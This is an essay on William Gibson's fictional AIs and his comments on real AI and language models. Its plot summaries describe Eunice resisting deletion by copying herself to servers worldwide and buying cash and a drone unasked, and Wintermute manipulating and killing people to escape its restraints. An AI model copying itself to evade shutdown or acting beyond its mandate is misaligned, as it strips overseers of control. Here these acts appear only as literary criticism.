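# William Gibson on generative AI and large language models

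## The AIs in Gibson's novels and his denial that he predicts the future

William Gibson (born 1948) is an American-Canadian science fiction writer who lives in Vancouver. His first novel, *Neuromancer* (1984), won the Hugo, Nebula and Philip K. Dick awards and popularised the word "cyberspace", which he had coined two years earlier in the short story "Burning Chrome". It remains the best-known novel of cyberpunk, a kind of science fiction about hackers, criminals and corporations in a run-down near future. After two sequels, Gibson moved his settings closer to the present with a trilogy about a near-future San Francisco, then three novels about the very recent past, starting with *Pattern Recognition* (2003). *The Peripheral* (2014) and its sequel *Agency* (2020) are set in the future again. The Science Fiction Hall of Fame inducted him in 2008 and the professional association SFWA named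 him a Grand Master in 2019, according to Locus' *William Gibson* (2019).

People ask Gibson about AI partly because AIs drive the plots of *Neuromancer* and *Agency* and because he has a reputation for predicting the future. In a 2020 review of *Agency* for the Los Angeles Times, Cory Doctorow called him "the most consistent predictor of our present".

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the questions have mostly concerned generative AI, which is software that produces text, images, sound or code after training on large collections of human-made examples. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are based on large language models, which are generative AI systems trained to predict text. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. The chatbot then writes its answers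 one fragment at a time. Gibson finished both novels before ChatGPT existed and drew on other sources for their AIs.

### Wintermute, Neuromancer and the Turing police

In *Neuromancer* a rich and secretive family, the Tessier-Ashpools, owns two AIs called Wintermute and Neuromancer, which are halves of one superintelligent entity. According to the book-review site MostlyFiction, their makers put barriers between them so that the Turing police would not destroy them. The Turing police, named after the mathematician Alan Turing, stop AIs from increasing their own intelligence. In a speech that Angry Bear's *Neuromancer* (2025) quotes, one character tells the hacker Case that an AI is free to "write cookbooks or whatever", but that Turing will wipe it the nanosecond it starts working out how to make itself smarter. The character adds that every AI has "an electro-magnetic shotgun wired to its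 forehead". The law also covers humans who help an AI, and Turing agents arrest Case for conspiring to augment one.

Wintermute wants to join with its other half and needs people to cut the hardware restraints, so it plans a burglary. It recruits a crew, including Case, through a man called Armitage, whose artificial personality was imposed on a broken soldier named Corto. Wintermute can speak through any telephone and take over any robot. According to the study-guide site SuperSummary, the dead include Corto, the Turing agents, and a Tessier-Ashpool child who had found a key. Wintermute kills the agents with machines that include a gardening robot, and it shows no remorse.

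Neuromancer has different abilities. It has a personality, and it stores copies of dead people. In the scene that LitCharts, another study guide, reproduces, it appears to Case as a boy on a beach, explains that its name combines nerves, romancer and necromancer, and invites him to stay there with a copy of his dead girlfriend, Linda Lee. Taciuch, in *Neuromancer Discussion Questions & Issues*, a set of university teaching notes, points out that Neuromancer does not know Linda's thoughts and cannot stop her from running into the water.

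The two AIs merge in the end, and the catastrophe that the Turing police feared does not happen. The science fiction writer and editor Eileen Gunn writes in *William Gibson's Neuromancer* (2022) that the AIs break their bonds with humans and look elsewhere for intellectual companionship.

### The Dixie Flatline construct

Case's adviser during the burglary is a construct, a recording of a dead person's skills and personality that can hold a conversation. This one is of Dixie Flatline, the hacker who taught Case. It is stored in read-only memory (ROM), a type of chip whose contents do not change. When Case first switches it on, in a scene excerpted in LitCharts' *Sense/Net Quotes in Neuromancer*, he talks to it briefly, disconnects and reconnects it, and finds that it does not recognize him. George Mason University's *Neuromancer Part 2* notes that it can keep new memories only when Case connects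 it to his computer.

Case asks the construct outright whether it is sentient. Mazer (2005), in *Reality and Humanity in Neuromancer*, suggests the reply may be the novel's most striking treatment of consciousness. The construct answers that it "feels like I am" but that it is "really just a bunch of ROM", and it supposes the question is one for philosophers. It says it is not likely to write Case a poem, whereas Wintermute might, though Wintermute "ain't no way human". A little earlier in the same conversation, which LitCharts also quotes, the construct says, "I'm not human either, but I respond like one."

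The construct knows everything Dixie knew about breaking into computers, and it knows that it is a construct. Cyberartsweb's *Immortal ROMs* includes a passage in which it is asked how being dead feels and replies that it doesn't. The construct wants only for Case to erase it when the job is over. Gunn describes it as flatter than the living Dixie and painfully aware that it is an unconvincing imitation.

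The construct looks more like a chatbot than any of Gibson's other early machines. A large language model's weights also stay fixed while people talk to it, and it can refer back to an earlier exchange only because other software feeds the text in again. But the construct preserves one man, whereas a language model learns from the writing of millions of people. The construct distinguishes a real AI from a recording by whether it might write a poem, and that test would class ChatGPT with the real AIs, since language models often write poems.

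### Eunice

*Agency* takes place partly in an alternative San Francisco in 2017, where Hillary Clinton has won the presidency. A start-up hires Verity Jane, a professional software tester, and gives her a pair of glasses through which a voice introduces itself as Eunice. Eunice is eight hours old. She identifies as African American and knows a great deal about nearly everything, but at first has no idea how she knows it (Letson and Wolfe, 2020, *Russell Letson and Gary K. Wolfe Review Agency by William Gibson*). She soon has a bag of cash delivered and orders a custom-built military-grade drone. When asked why, she says that it gives the two of them agency, which she defines as "capacity to act".

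The novel reveals Eunice's origin slowly. SuperSummary's *Agency* gives the most detailed account. The US military had a project called UNISS (Untethered Noetic Irregular Support System, hence "Eunice") that tried to upload the skills of elite personnel into autonomous machines for use in conflict zones. One volunteer was a Navy chief, Marlene Miller, who later died in an explosion in Afghanistan. The project combined her uploaded skills with artificial intelligence, and Eunice's personality was an unplanned by-product. A reader's notes, *Random Notes on Agency by William Gibson* (2025), agree about Miller but credit the invention to Cursion, the start-up's parent company. Doctorow's review in the Los Angeles Times supports the military origin, describing Cursion's people as grifters who stole a secret military AI and hoped to make a business of it.

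This world has no Turing police. The only check on Eunice is the power of her owner, Cursion, to delete her. Cursion tries but fails because her semi-independent sub-agents have already smuggled copies of her to server farms around the world. She comes back, announces in a livestream that she is nobody's property, and invites anyone on Earth to get in touch. She also spares an enemy she could kill, and her network helps the president defuse a nuclear crisis.

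In *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love a Superintelligent AI*, Millay (2020) focuses mainly on how quickly the characters come to love Eunice, the AI. Verity lets Eunice choose her seat in a coffee shop and weeps when Eunice vanishes. Millay suspects that the happy ending is meant to trap readers into cheering as a superintelligence takes charge of all life on Earth. Only one character, Rainey, seriously objects.

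### Computers as a metaphor for memory

In an interview with the critic Larry McCaffery, Gibson described what the machines in his early books were for. *An Interview with William Gibson* (McCaffery, 1988) first appeared in the *Mississippi Review*, and a later version dates the conversation to August 1986, in Vancouver. Many readers will have seen the line with a later date, because Wikiquote's *William Gibson* takes it from a 1991 anthology.

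McCaffery suggested that Gibson used computers for their sound and their value as images, without much familiarity with how they work. Gibson agreed. "[C]omputers in my books are simply a metaphor for human memory," he said, adding that he was interested in how memory makes people who they are and how easily it changes. The metaphor fits the characters in *Neuromancer* closely. The construct has a past but cannot add to it. Armitage has someone else's memories written over his own. Linda Lee goes on living, in some sense, because Neuromancer remembers her.

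The Wikiquote version leaves out what Gibson said next, which matters more to anyone connecting the novel to real AI. He told McCaffery that the computer memory in *Neuromancer* is "much more like human memory than it's ever likely to be". He was warning that his machines did not resemble real ones. The warning is also a small forecast, and arguably a poor one, because a large language model stores what it has learned across its weights and reconstructs it with errors, which is closer to human recall than the way a 1986 disc drive stored data.

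He had not known about disc drives either. When he bought an Apple II, he expected an exotic crystalline object, and he called the shop to ask what was making the noise. He said his ignorance had allowed him to romanticise computers.

### Hits and misses

In 2014 Gibson told Joseph Walsh, in Vice's *William Gibson Talks Cyberpunk, Cyberspace, and His Experiences in Hollywood*, that he had spent more interview time qualifying or denying his prescience than on any other topic. He said people have an old habit of choosing to "account for the alleged soothsayer's hits and ignore his misses". He said he had missed "multitudes of things" and called the hits "just clickbait".

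Gibson's denial that he predicts the future is modest and also statistically sound. A novel set in the future contains hundreds of guesses, and some will come true by luck. Nobody can judge the author's foresight without also counting the guesses that were wrong.

When *Time* magazine asked Gibson in January 2020 what he had got wrong, he began with mobile phones. He said in Kluger (2020), *Sci-Fi Novelist William Gibson on the Invention of the Term "Cyberspace"*, that a bright twelve-year-old who picked up *Neuromancer* today might think the book was about something happening to all the cell phones. Their absence affects the AI plot too, since Wintermute, a mind that can reach anywhere, contacts Case by ringing a bank of payphones in a hotel lobby.

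His second example was the Soviet Union. He could not imagine its complete collapse, so he wrote it as an economic backwater that was not fully capitalist. He told Kluger that he would have been "right on the dot" if he had simply called it Russia. Gibson counts this as a miss, but Gunn, an admirer rereading the same novel, counts it as a hit, writing that the book has Russians in it but "presciently" no Soviets.

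The internet also turned out differently from cyberspace, the idea for which Gibson is most famous. In Michigan Public's *William Gibson Says Today's Internet Is Nothing Like What He Envisioned* (2020), he said he had expected the internet to be a mysterious and sexy place, but it turned out to consist mostly of "utterly banal and silly stuff". In the same broadcast he described a wrong assumption about the near future. While writing *Agency*, he assumed that Clinton would win in 2016, and on the morning after the election he realized that his manuscript was set in a 2017 that would not happen. He saved the book by making its world an alternative timeline.

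Gibson also made a lucky guess in *Agency*. The crisis in the plot centres on the Syrian town of Qamishli, and a real crisis reached the town shortly before publication. Wolfe, in Letson and Wolfe, wondered whether Gibson's guesses were "either lucky or just spooky".

### Why the novels are weak evidence of what Gibson believes

If Wintermute is read as Gibson's warning about AI and Eunice as his endorsement of it, the two are hard to reconcile as his considered view of real machines. Even *Neuromancer* alone gives mixed evidence, since the Turing agents have good reason to fear Wintermute, but the merger does humanity no obvious harm.

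Much of what the AIs do follows from the needs of the plot. Gibson told McCaffery that he was so inexperienced when he wrote *Neuromancer* that he borrowed the proven framework of the underworld heist, and that he never had a clear idea of the ending except that the crew "had to score big". A heist needs a mastermind and something locked away, and Wintermute is both. In Peper (2020), *Tracking Reality's "Fuckedness Quotient"*, Gibson described the starting idea for *Agency* as a sort of upbeat digital *Thelma & Louise*. Its working title was *Tulpagotchi*, which he explained as a cross between an occult thought-form and the Tamagotchi digital pet. A story about two companions on the run gives its author reasons to make the AI likeable, whether or not real AI will be.

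Gibson also denies having the intentions that such readings assume. He told McCaffery that his aim was not to provide "specific predictions or judgments". In a 2011 interview with The Paris Review, he said that when he finished *Neuromancer* he "didn't care what it meant". Writing well feels to him like a lucid dream, and afterwards he has little theory about why a story came out as it did. He holds that novels about imaginary futures are necessarily about the time when they were written, which would make *Neuromancer* evidence about the early 1980s.

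Gibson's account of his own work deserves some suspicion, because he is tired of being called a prophet and so has a motive to play down what he meant. His novels do at least show which ideas he returns to. In 1984 and again in 2020, he wrote about a talking machine made from a dead person, first Dixie Flatline and then Marlene Miller, who became Eunice. His interviews about *Agency* are firmer evidence of his views on AI, because he also discussed real AI in them. The idea of starting from a human mind came up there too.

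## What Gibson said about machine intelligence before ChatGPT

Most of Gibson's remarks about real AI from before ChatGPT come from publicity for *Zero History* in September 2010 and for *Agency* in early 2020. In 2010 he was thinking about Google, and in 2020 about digital assistants and uploaded minds. Language models don't come up in any of these interviews, although OpenAI had announced an early one, GPT-2, in February 2019. Any comparison between his ideas and language models therefore comes from later readers.

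### Google as a coral reef

In the summer of 2010 Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, told an interviewer that most people don't want Google to answer their questions. "They want Google to tell them what they should be doing next," he said. In his New York Times opinion essay *Google's Earth*, Gibson (2010) agreed with Schmidt, "though with some rather complicated qualifiers".

Gibson began by saying that science fiction writers had imagined computers that give advice, above all HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, but had never imagined Google. HAL was a separate thing, "a genie in a bottle", which a person could picture owning, whereas Google has no single location and is also a very large corporation. He said people would love a private genie to make the world easier to navigate. Google does that, but it also makes them visible to the world, and they blame Google when they notice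 everyone looking in.

Gibson then wrote that each search adds a little to Google, making its users "unpaid content-providers" and the whole "a sort of coral reef of human minds and their products". He used this to explain why Schmidt's remark made people uneasy. Someone who asked a genie about dinner and was told to see a film would probably go, intrigued, but would be annoyed if Google did the same and would search again. "We never imagined that artificial intelligence would be like this," he wrote. "We imagined discrete entities. Genies."

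The rest of the essay is about power. Gibson wrote that lawmakers always arrive after the technology, while companies like Google build what he called the core architectures of the future. Cyberspace, he argued, used to be somewhere people visited, but it has "everted", or turned inside out, and colonised the physical world. He rejected the usual comparison of Google to the Panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a warder at the centre can watch every inmate. (Salon's *William Gibson jacks into Google's cool menace* (2010) had made that comparison barely a week earlier.) Google has no warder at the centre, Gibson argued, because its users are both the people under surveillance and the cells of the eye that watches them. They take part all the time but have no say in what the company decides, which makes them "citizens, but without rights".

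He was fairly tentative about all this. In the INDY Week interview published as *Zero History*, he said he had probably made the same points dozens of times and had merely strung them together. He wondered whether the piece had a position. He thought he was saying "This is what I think Google is", and that he didn't know what anyone would do about it.

The Society Pages' *The Google Matrix* objects that the coral reef sounds less like artificial intelligence than like Karl Marx's "general intellect", the accumulated knowledge of a society that its machines put to work. That seems fair for the Google of 2010, because the people who wrote and linked web pages supplied most of the intelligence in its search results. The objection applies less well to a language model, which also draws on accumulated human knowledge but composes new answers from it.

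The reef is a good image for a language model, though not quite in the way Gibson used it. In a real reef, a thin layer of living polyps covers a mass of limestone left by earlier polyps. Google depended on the living layer, since new searches, clicks and pages reached it every second. A trained model is closer to the limestone. If its developers cut it off from the internet and from all but one of its users, it would answer that user just as well. Some live connection can remain, because companies may train later versions on people's conversations, and a chatbot with a search tool reads live pages. The phrase "unpaid content-providers" fits language models more directly than the reef does, because developers trained them on the work of many writers without paying them.

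Gibson's contrast between genies and reefs has held up less well. A chatbot is made of reef material, but it has a single voice and people address it as an individual. They also ask it what to do next, and many would follow the film recommendation.

### His doubt that fictional AI would ever exist

A week after the essay, the website io9 interviewed Gibson in person and asked whether he really saw Google becoming an AI. He answered that he didn't expect it to become one "in the sense that we've imagined AI", and added, "But I'm not convinced that anything ever will" (*William Gibson reveals a “secret experiment” in his Bridge Trilogy*).

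Gibson compared AI to virtual reality, which people had once believed would require goggles, gloves and padded rooms. By 2010 virtual reality did not seem to be going that way, and he suggested that people might be making the same mistake about AI. He asked whether AI might turn out to be "something made up in large part of other human beings" rather than HAL. It would never sleep, be incredibly smart and never forget anything. He thought that might be stranger than a computer "that could argue with you that it was sentient". Because he posed the idea as a question, it is better read as speculation than as a forecast.

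Gibson also had a theory of why people expected HAL. He told io9 that scientists may have thought about AI systematically, but "on the street it's a myth", and people respond to the myth. The interviewer suggested that the myth dated from the 1950s, when computers were large boxes. Gibson pointed at the interviewer's laptop and said that it was a brain in a box, but that the intelligence was in "what the box is connected to". He had been thinking along these lines since at least 1986, when he told McCaffery he suspected that Sigmund Freud "has a lot to do with steam engines". He seems to have meant that people picture the mind in terms of the machines they have.

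As of late 2026, language models write working software, prove new mathematical theorems, hold long conversations and can argue, if asked, that they are sentient. If the AI "we've imagined" is a machine that people can talk to and that does difficult intellectual work, Gibson's doubt was proved wrong in less than two decades. The doubt is harder to settle if that AI must also have an inner life and wishes of its own, because there is no agreed test for an inner life.

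The details are just as mixed. "Never sleeps" is true of a language model, but "never forgets anything" suits a search index much better, since a model sometimes reproduces its training text incorrectly. The remark about the laptop has dated worst, because a small language model can run on a laptop with no internet connection, so at least some of the intelligence is in the laptop itself.

Gibson told io9 that perhaps in thirty years, by 2040, there would be an X, "a thing that some love and some think is fucking us up", and people would laugh at the old belief in intelligent computers. Generative AI already fits the description of X, but the people who love it and the people who fear it mostly call it artificial intelligence, and few of them find the idea of intelligent computers laughable.

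### A human mind inside the machine

Ten years later, interviewers asked Gibson whether Eunice, the AI in *Agency*, could exist, and he mostly said he didn't know. "I don't know how close we are to that artificial intelligence," he told the radio host Molly Wood in an interview published on 22 January (Wood (2020), *In William Gibson's new novel, AI is actually the good guy*). He said he was only trying to imagine naturalistically what it might be like and how people might react. The next day, *Time* published an interview in which Kluger asked whether he envisioned a world partly populated by Eunices. "I'm not positive," Gibson said, and "even people who know a lot about AI are divided."

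Gibson then told Kluger that "it's been posited" that the likeliest form of sentient AI is "a heavily modified human consciousness in a living human body", which would have the system's full powers but would no longer count as human. He did not say who had posited this or whether he agreed. The headline's words "How AI Could be Truly Intelligent" nonetheless encourage readers to take the idea as Gibson's own theory. In his next sentence to Kluger, Gibson did speak for himself, calling all his Eunice-like characters "really a longing for a better Siri or Alexa".

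NPR's broadcast in March 2020 also blurred the distinction between Gibson's own views and those he was reporting. In the narration on Michigan Public, the reporter says Gibson "thinks" that AI will need human sensibility to reach the next level. In the recording that follows, Gibson says that over the past few years he has "more and more frequently encountered people saying" something of the kind. They think the real change might come from an uploaded consciousness that engineers then augment with existing AI, rather than from an intelligence built from the ground up. (The web text has "uploaded healing consciousness", where "healing" is probably a mishearing of "human".) Lev Grossman, a novelist and former book critic for *Time*, not Gibson, says the piece's most quotable line about AI, "You have an artificial intelligence that is everywhere".

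In a third version, Gibson told Wood there was "some thought" that the best systems would be "hybrid human AI", which would be the really smart kind "because it will be able to understand us". By the end of that sentence, he may have been giving his own view rather than reporting other people's.

The three versions differ. In *Time* the human being keeps a living body, on NPR the mind has left the body, and on Wood's programme Gibson did not specify. Eunice, whose makers combined a dead woman's uploaded skills with AI, is closest to the NPR version. Gibson raised the idea three times in about two months, so it clearly interested him, though he may not have believed it.

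At a 1989 science fiction convention in Edmonton, Wershler-Henry asked Gibson how much self his characters keep after being turned into constructs like Dixie Flatline (*Queen Victoria's Personal Spook, Psychic Legbreakers, Snakes and Catfood*, 1989). Gibson said that his books raise the question and that "I can't answer it". He said people who seriously considered downloading minds into machines were "crazier than a sackful of rats", and he called the idea "monstrous". By then, recorded people had appeared in two of his three novels. He was also baffled by the engineers who wanted to build cyberspace, which he had meant as a metaphor for his ambivalence about twentieth-century media.

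Gibson may have softened over the next thirty years, or he may still have found the idea monstrous in 2020 and seen no reason to say so while promoting a novel that depends on it. The interviews don't settle which. But the 1989 conversation shows that he could build stories on a technology while despising the project of making it real, which is a good reason not to treat Eunice as a proposal.

The idea he passed on has not come true so far. Developers made AI far more capable without uploading anybody. The human material they needed came from the writing of millions of people, not from one person's brain. That writing also gave the models some of what the hybrid was supposed to provide, since a system trained on letters, novels and arguments learns a good deal about how people think and talk. Whether this amounts to understanding people is disputed.

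### A friendly AI and a "semi-singularity"

Wood asked Gibson why he had made Eunice choose to act for humanity. "For me, it was more a matter of why not?" he replied. He considered the opposite story a cliché, since everyone was used to the AI "becoming Skynet", the system that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films. He also thought the times could do with more empathy. He was explaining a choice about the story, and did not tell Wood whether a real AI would be kind or dangerous.

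Gibson was more forthcoming about the singularity, the supposed moment when a superintelligent machine passes beyond human comprehension. He told John Thornhill of the Financial Times that he was amused by the obsession with what Silicon Valley calls the "nerd rapture" (Thornhill (2020), reposted on a blog as *William Gibson on is new cli-fi novel AGENCY*). Both the fear of it and the enthusiasm for it struck him as "a sort of quasi-religious mass movement thing". He described the versions in his own fiction as "semi-singularities", in which a great deal changes, sometimes terribly, but nothing arrives at "some sort of perfect godhead", good or bad.

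The ending of *All Tomorrow's Parties* (1999), in which a singularity emerges, still bothered Gibson. He told Kluger that he had in effect written "and it happens". Given the chance, he would have taken a two-month break and gone over the last thirty pages again.

Gibson was describing how he handles the singularity in his novels, but since he calls belief in it quasi-religious, he presumably doesn't share it. He told Thornhill more broadly that the people who invent a technology "can't begin to imagine how it will actually affect the world" if everyone ends up using it. He said much the same about the internet's optimistic pioneers to Woodend (2020), in *Imagining the Future with William Gibson*: "You don't have a clue what people will do with this stuff." If he is right, that is a reason to doubt confident predictions about AI from its builders, whether they promise paradise or extinction,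 and equally from novelists. Thornhill found him far more alarmed by pandemics and climate collapse than by AI.

### The fictional AIs beside a language model

The table compares three of Gibson's machines with a current language model of the kind behind a chatbot.

| | Source material | Goals | Memory | Ability to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dixie Flatline construct | One dead hacker | Helps Case, wants erasure | Fixed; adds to it only while connected | Works through Case's computer |
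| Wintermute | Designed as half of a larger mind | To join its other half | Carries long plans through | Telephones, robots, recruited humans |
| Eunice | One Navy chief's skills, plus AI | Forms her own | Keeps learning; copies survive deletion | Money, drones, sub-agents, hired people |
| Language model | The writing of millions of people | Depend on training and the user's request | Fixed weights, plus text that software feeds in | Text only, unless software carries out its commands |

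Eunice resembles a language model in two ways, although she came about very differently. Nobody planned her personality, just as nobody programs a language model's abilities one by one; skills such as translation emerge during training. At first she also knows a great deal without knowing how she knows it. Similarly, a language model usually cannot trace an answer to the documents it was trained on.

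Wintermute is furthest from today's language models in its goals. It wants one thing from the start and uses everyone it meets to get it. Developers train a language model first to predict text, then to give helpful answers and finish tasks, and it works on whatever a user asks. It may still do things the user didn't intend, because training can also produce habits that nobody wanted. But developers have built machines that can do useful work without giving them a single lifelong purpose like Wintermute's.

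Gibson's most settled views were about memory. In 2010 he told INDY Week that his early books had suggested that "what we are is memory", and that he thought he still believed it. He said humans are unusual in having built systems that let memory outlive the individual, and mentioned cuneiform tablets, libraries and laptops. A language model could go on that list, but it is an odd addition because it blends together the words of different authors, which a library keeps separate and intact. A model can imitate a particular dead person if someone supplies enough of that person's letters, but the imitation still draws mostly on other people's writing.

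Current systems have come closest to the fiction in their ability to act. A language model produces only text, but other software can treat some of that text as commands. The model writes an instruction in an agreed format, and a program carries it out, for example by searching the web or sending an email. The program returns the result to the model as new text, and the model responds with the next instruction. Companies sell systems that run this loop as "agents", and some of these agents can spend money through accounts that the user connects. This resembles the way Wintermute does much of its work by telephoning people. Eunice goes further than these products are meant to go, since she arranges cash and a drone before Verity knows why.

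By the end of the novel, Eunice is using her powers sparingly. The novelist Rudy Rucker had expected her to stop the nuclear war, and noticed that the president manages it nearly alone, "with only a light, unseen nudge from Eunice" (Rucker (2020), in *Discussing AGENCY with William Gibson + Excerpts*, emails between the two men). In Rucker's reading, Eunice instead opens up the internet and AI to everyone, like "Product support by a benevolent god". In his published replies, Gibson doesn't address the point about AI. He wrote about Verity, whom he considered a witness and not a heroine, and about how fond he had become of one character's apartment.

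Gibson's remark to Kluger about Siri and Alexa is a smaller claim than Rucker's, and it has probably aged best of his statements about AI from before ChatGPT. In January 2020 those assistants could set a timer or play a song, but they couldn't follow anything complicated. When Verity puts on the glasses, she gets an assistant that can follow a long conversation and then do the errand, and by 2026 companies were selling something recognisably like it.

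## What Gibson has said since ChatGPT

Twelve web and news searches in English, Spanish, German and French found no dated remark by Gibson, after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, on generative AI or the companies that make it. Some of the searches looked for posts on X and Bluesky by @GreatDismal, his social media name, but they did not establish whether he has a Bluesky account. The searches also did not reach his feed or the full text of Wired's November 2026 feature on the television version of *Neuromancer*, so he may well have said something in one of those places.

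If Gibson has been silent, the reason may be that he has had no new novel to promote. Most of his earlier comments on AI came from publicity for new novels, and the biography in *Special Guest Appearance by William Gibson*, from the Vancouver science fiction convention VCON, lists none after *Agency*. No account of anything he said at VCON has surfaced either.

The views of two writers often grouped with Gibson in histories of cyberpunk are easier to establish. Bruce Sterling, who wrote *The Difference Engine* with Gibson, discussed the AI boom in a Newsweek article, observing that tech manias are common now "because they're easily spread through social media" (quoted in Boing Boing's *Cyberpunk legend Bruce Sterling tackles the rise of artificial intelligence*, 2023). Neal Stephenson was still discussing AI in October 2026, including the work he chooses not to hand over to it, in an interview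 with Rose (2026), *When Technology Outruns Its Institutions*.

Authors' campaigns over AI training don't establish Gibson's position. In July 2023 the Authors Guild (2023) announced that more than 15,000 writers and supporters had signed a letter asking AI companies to obtain consent from authors, credit them and pay them, for past training and for future use. The announcement names 22 signers, including Margaret Atwood and Jonathan Franzen. Gibson is not among them, but he may be among the thousands it doesn't name. Penguin Random House, which publishes him, joined a similar statement in October 2024, though its signature doesn't commit its authors. According to Penguin Random House's *PRH Joins Worldwide Coalition Condemning Unlicensed Use of Creative Works* (2024), the statement called unlicensed training a "major, unjust threat" to the livelihoods of the works' creators.

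Gibson's 2010 phrase "unpaid content-providers" described Google's users. He may think that novelists deserve payment from AI companies, but that remark isn't evidence of it.

### How to read his feed

Most of what Gibson posts on X is other people's writing. Gizmodo's *The Apocalyptic Retweets of William Gibson* (2021) describes him reposting news almost without comment, and faster than he could read the linked articles. His reposts included stories about Israel's killing of a nuclear scientist with a remotely operated AI sniper rifle and a motorist who freed a ram from a barbed wire fence.

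Gibson presumably thought the rifle story was worth passing on, but his repost doesn't show whether the weapon alarmed him, whether he believed the report, or what he thought about AI in general. Gizmodo finds "relentless, churning dread" in the stream as a whole, which may be right, but a reader who focused on the animal posts would get a different impression of him. If he has reposted articles about ChatGPT, those reposts are weak evidence of what he was reading and weaker evidence of what he thought.

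His own words, whether in a post, reply or quote post, are much better evidence. They still need a date and a link to his account, or an archived copy. Screenshots are easy to fake, and even a genuine one, if undated, might show a remark about older technology. Any screenshot of Gibson on AI is unverified until someone traces it to the original post.

### The Apple TV series

The searches found one statement by Gibson from after November 2022, and it is about television. At the end of February 2024, Apple announced a series based on *Neuromancer*, created by Graham Roland and JD Dillard. The synopsis in MacRumors' *Apple to Adapt William Gibson's Cyberpunk Novel 'Neuromancer' for TV+* (2024) describes a "super-hacker", a "razor-girl assassin" and a heist on a corporate dynasty. It doesn't mention an AI, even though an AI plans the heist in the novel and ChatGPT had been famous for more than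 a year.

Gibson described his role in the TV adaptation of *Neuromancer* on X. According to The Mary Sue's *William Gibson's 'Neuromancer' Is Finally Getting the TV Series Adaptation*, he said he mostly answered questions from the showrunner and the director, which was a good deal of work, but had no creative control or "veto power". He added that the adaptation was not his creation and would not "be the book".

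The series premieres on 22 January 2027 with Gibson as an executive producer, a title that doesn't by itself give him the veto he said he lacked. *'Neuromancer' Wants to Be More Than the Book's Legacy* (Carter, 2026) summarises the Wired feature in which Roland and Dillard described working with him. Dillard recalled Gibson going through the whole novel with them, including what he had struggled with at the time and what he had wanted to do but couldn't. Roland said they cared much more about pleasing Gibson than pleasing viewers.

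The series also gives Wintermute an origin story, which Carter lists among the showrunners' creative liberties. Some of it may come from those conversations, but Carter doesn't say so. Unless Gibson says the origin story is his, it is evidence of what Roland and Dillard think an AI's beginnings should look like on television in 2027, not of what Gibson meant in 1984 or what he thinks of AI now.

The showrunners don't present the series as a comment on current technology either, at least in the remarks that Carter quotes. Dillard said they wanted to recreate "what it felt like reading this for the first time in 1984". Roland told viewers not to look for a later version of the phone in their pocket, because the show is set in "its own world". In 2014, by contrast, Gibson told Vice that if he were directing a film of the book he would "update it conceptually" and drop the word "cyberspace",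 which he considered close to an anachronism. He said he had told this to everyone who had ever considered filming it. He was talking about networks, though, and didn't say what he would do with the AIs.

### The claim that he "got there first"

Other people have been readier to connect Gibson with the new AI. *William Gibson's Neuromancer*, a May 2023 essay on the website The Collidescope (not Gunn's piece with the same title), cites recent developments in AI as a reason to revisit ideas in the novel that "have become – or soon may become – reality". *What William Gibson got right (and wrong) about AI in Neuromancer*, a post on the blog of the software company Pootlepress, concludes that "Gibson got there first". It notes that Wintermute and Neuromancer are conscious, have goals and want freedom, and that today's AI leaders warn of "unaligned superintelligence".

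That argument compares a novel with a warning. If AI leaders are afraid of something like Wintermute, then Gibson described what they fear, but he didn't predict a machine that exists. Others had described it before him. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any human could design still better machines and leave human intelligence far behind. Three years later, the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* showed the computer HAL 9000 killing astronauts.

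Pootlepress also counts Wintermute's manipulation of people into doing its work as a correct prediction. This one is closer to reality, since AI agents can now send messages to people, though they normally do so at a user's request, while Wintermute acts for its own purpose. Gibson complained in 2014 that people fail to list the things he got wrong, but the post does at least list some.

The same habit appears in writing about his other books. Gizmodo repeats an art critic's remark that *Count Zero* (1986), the sequel to *Neuromancer*, "almost precisely nailed" NFTs, the tradeable digital certificates of ownership that became a craze in 2021. In the passage, a gallery manager telephones a broker to buy "points" in an artist's work. He will probably never see the work and may later sell the points by phone. This does resemble NFT trading, but the British Rail pension fund had bought art as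 an investment in the 1970s, so Gibson could have been exaggerating something that already existed. VCON similarly describes his gift as "less prediction than observation".

Gibson's coral reef image is a better basis than Wintermute for crediting him with foresight about language models, but Pootlepress and The Collidescope both argue from *Neuromancer*.
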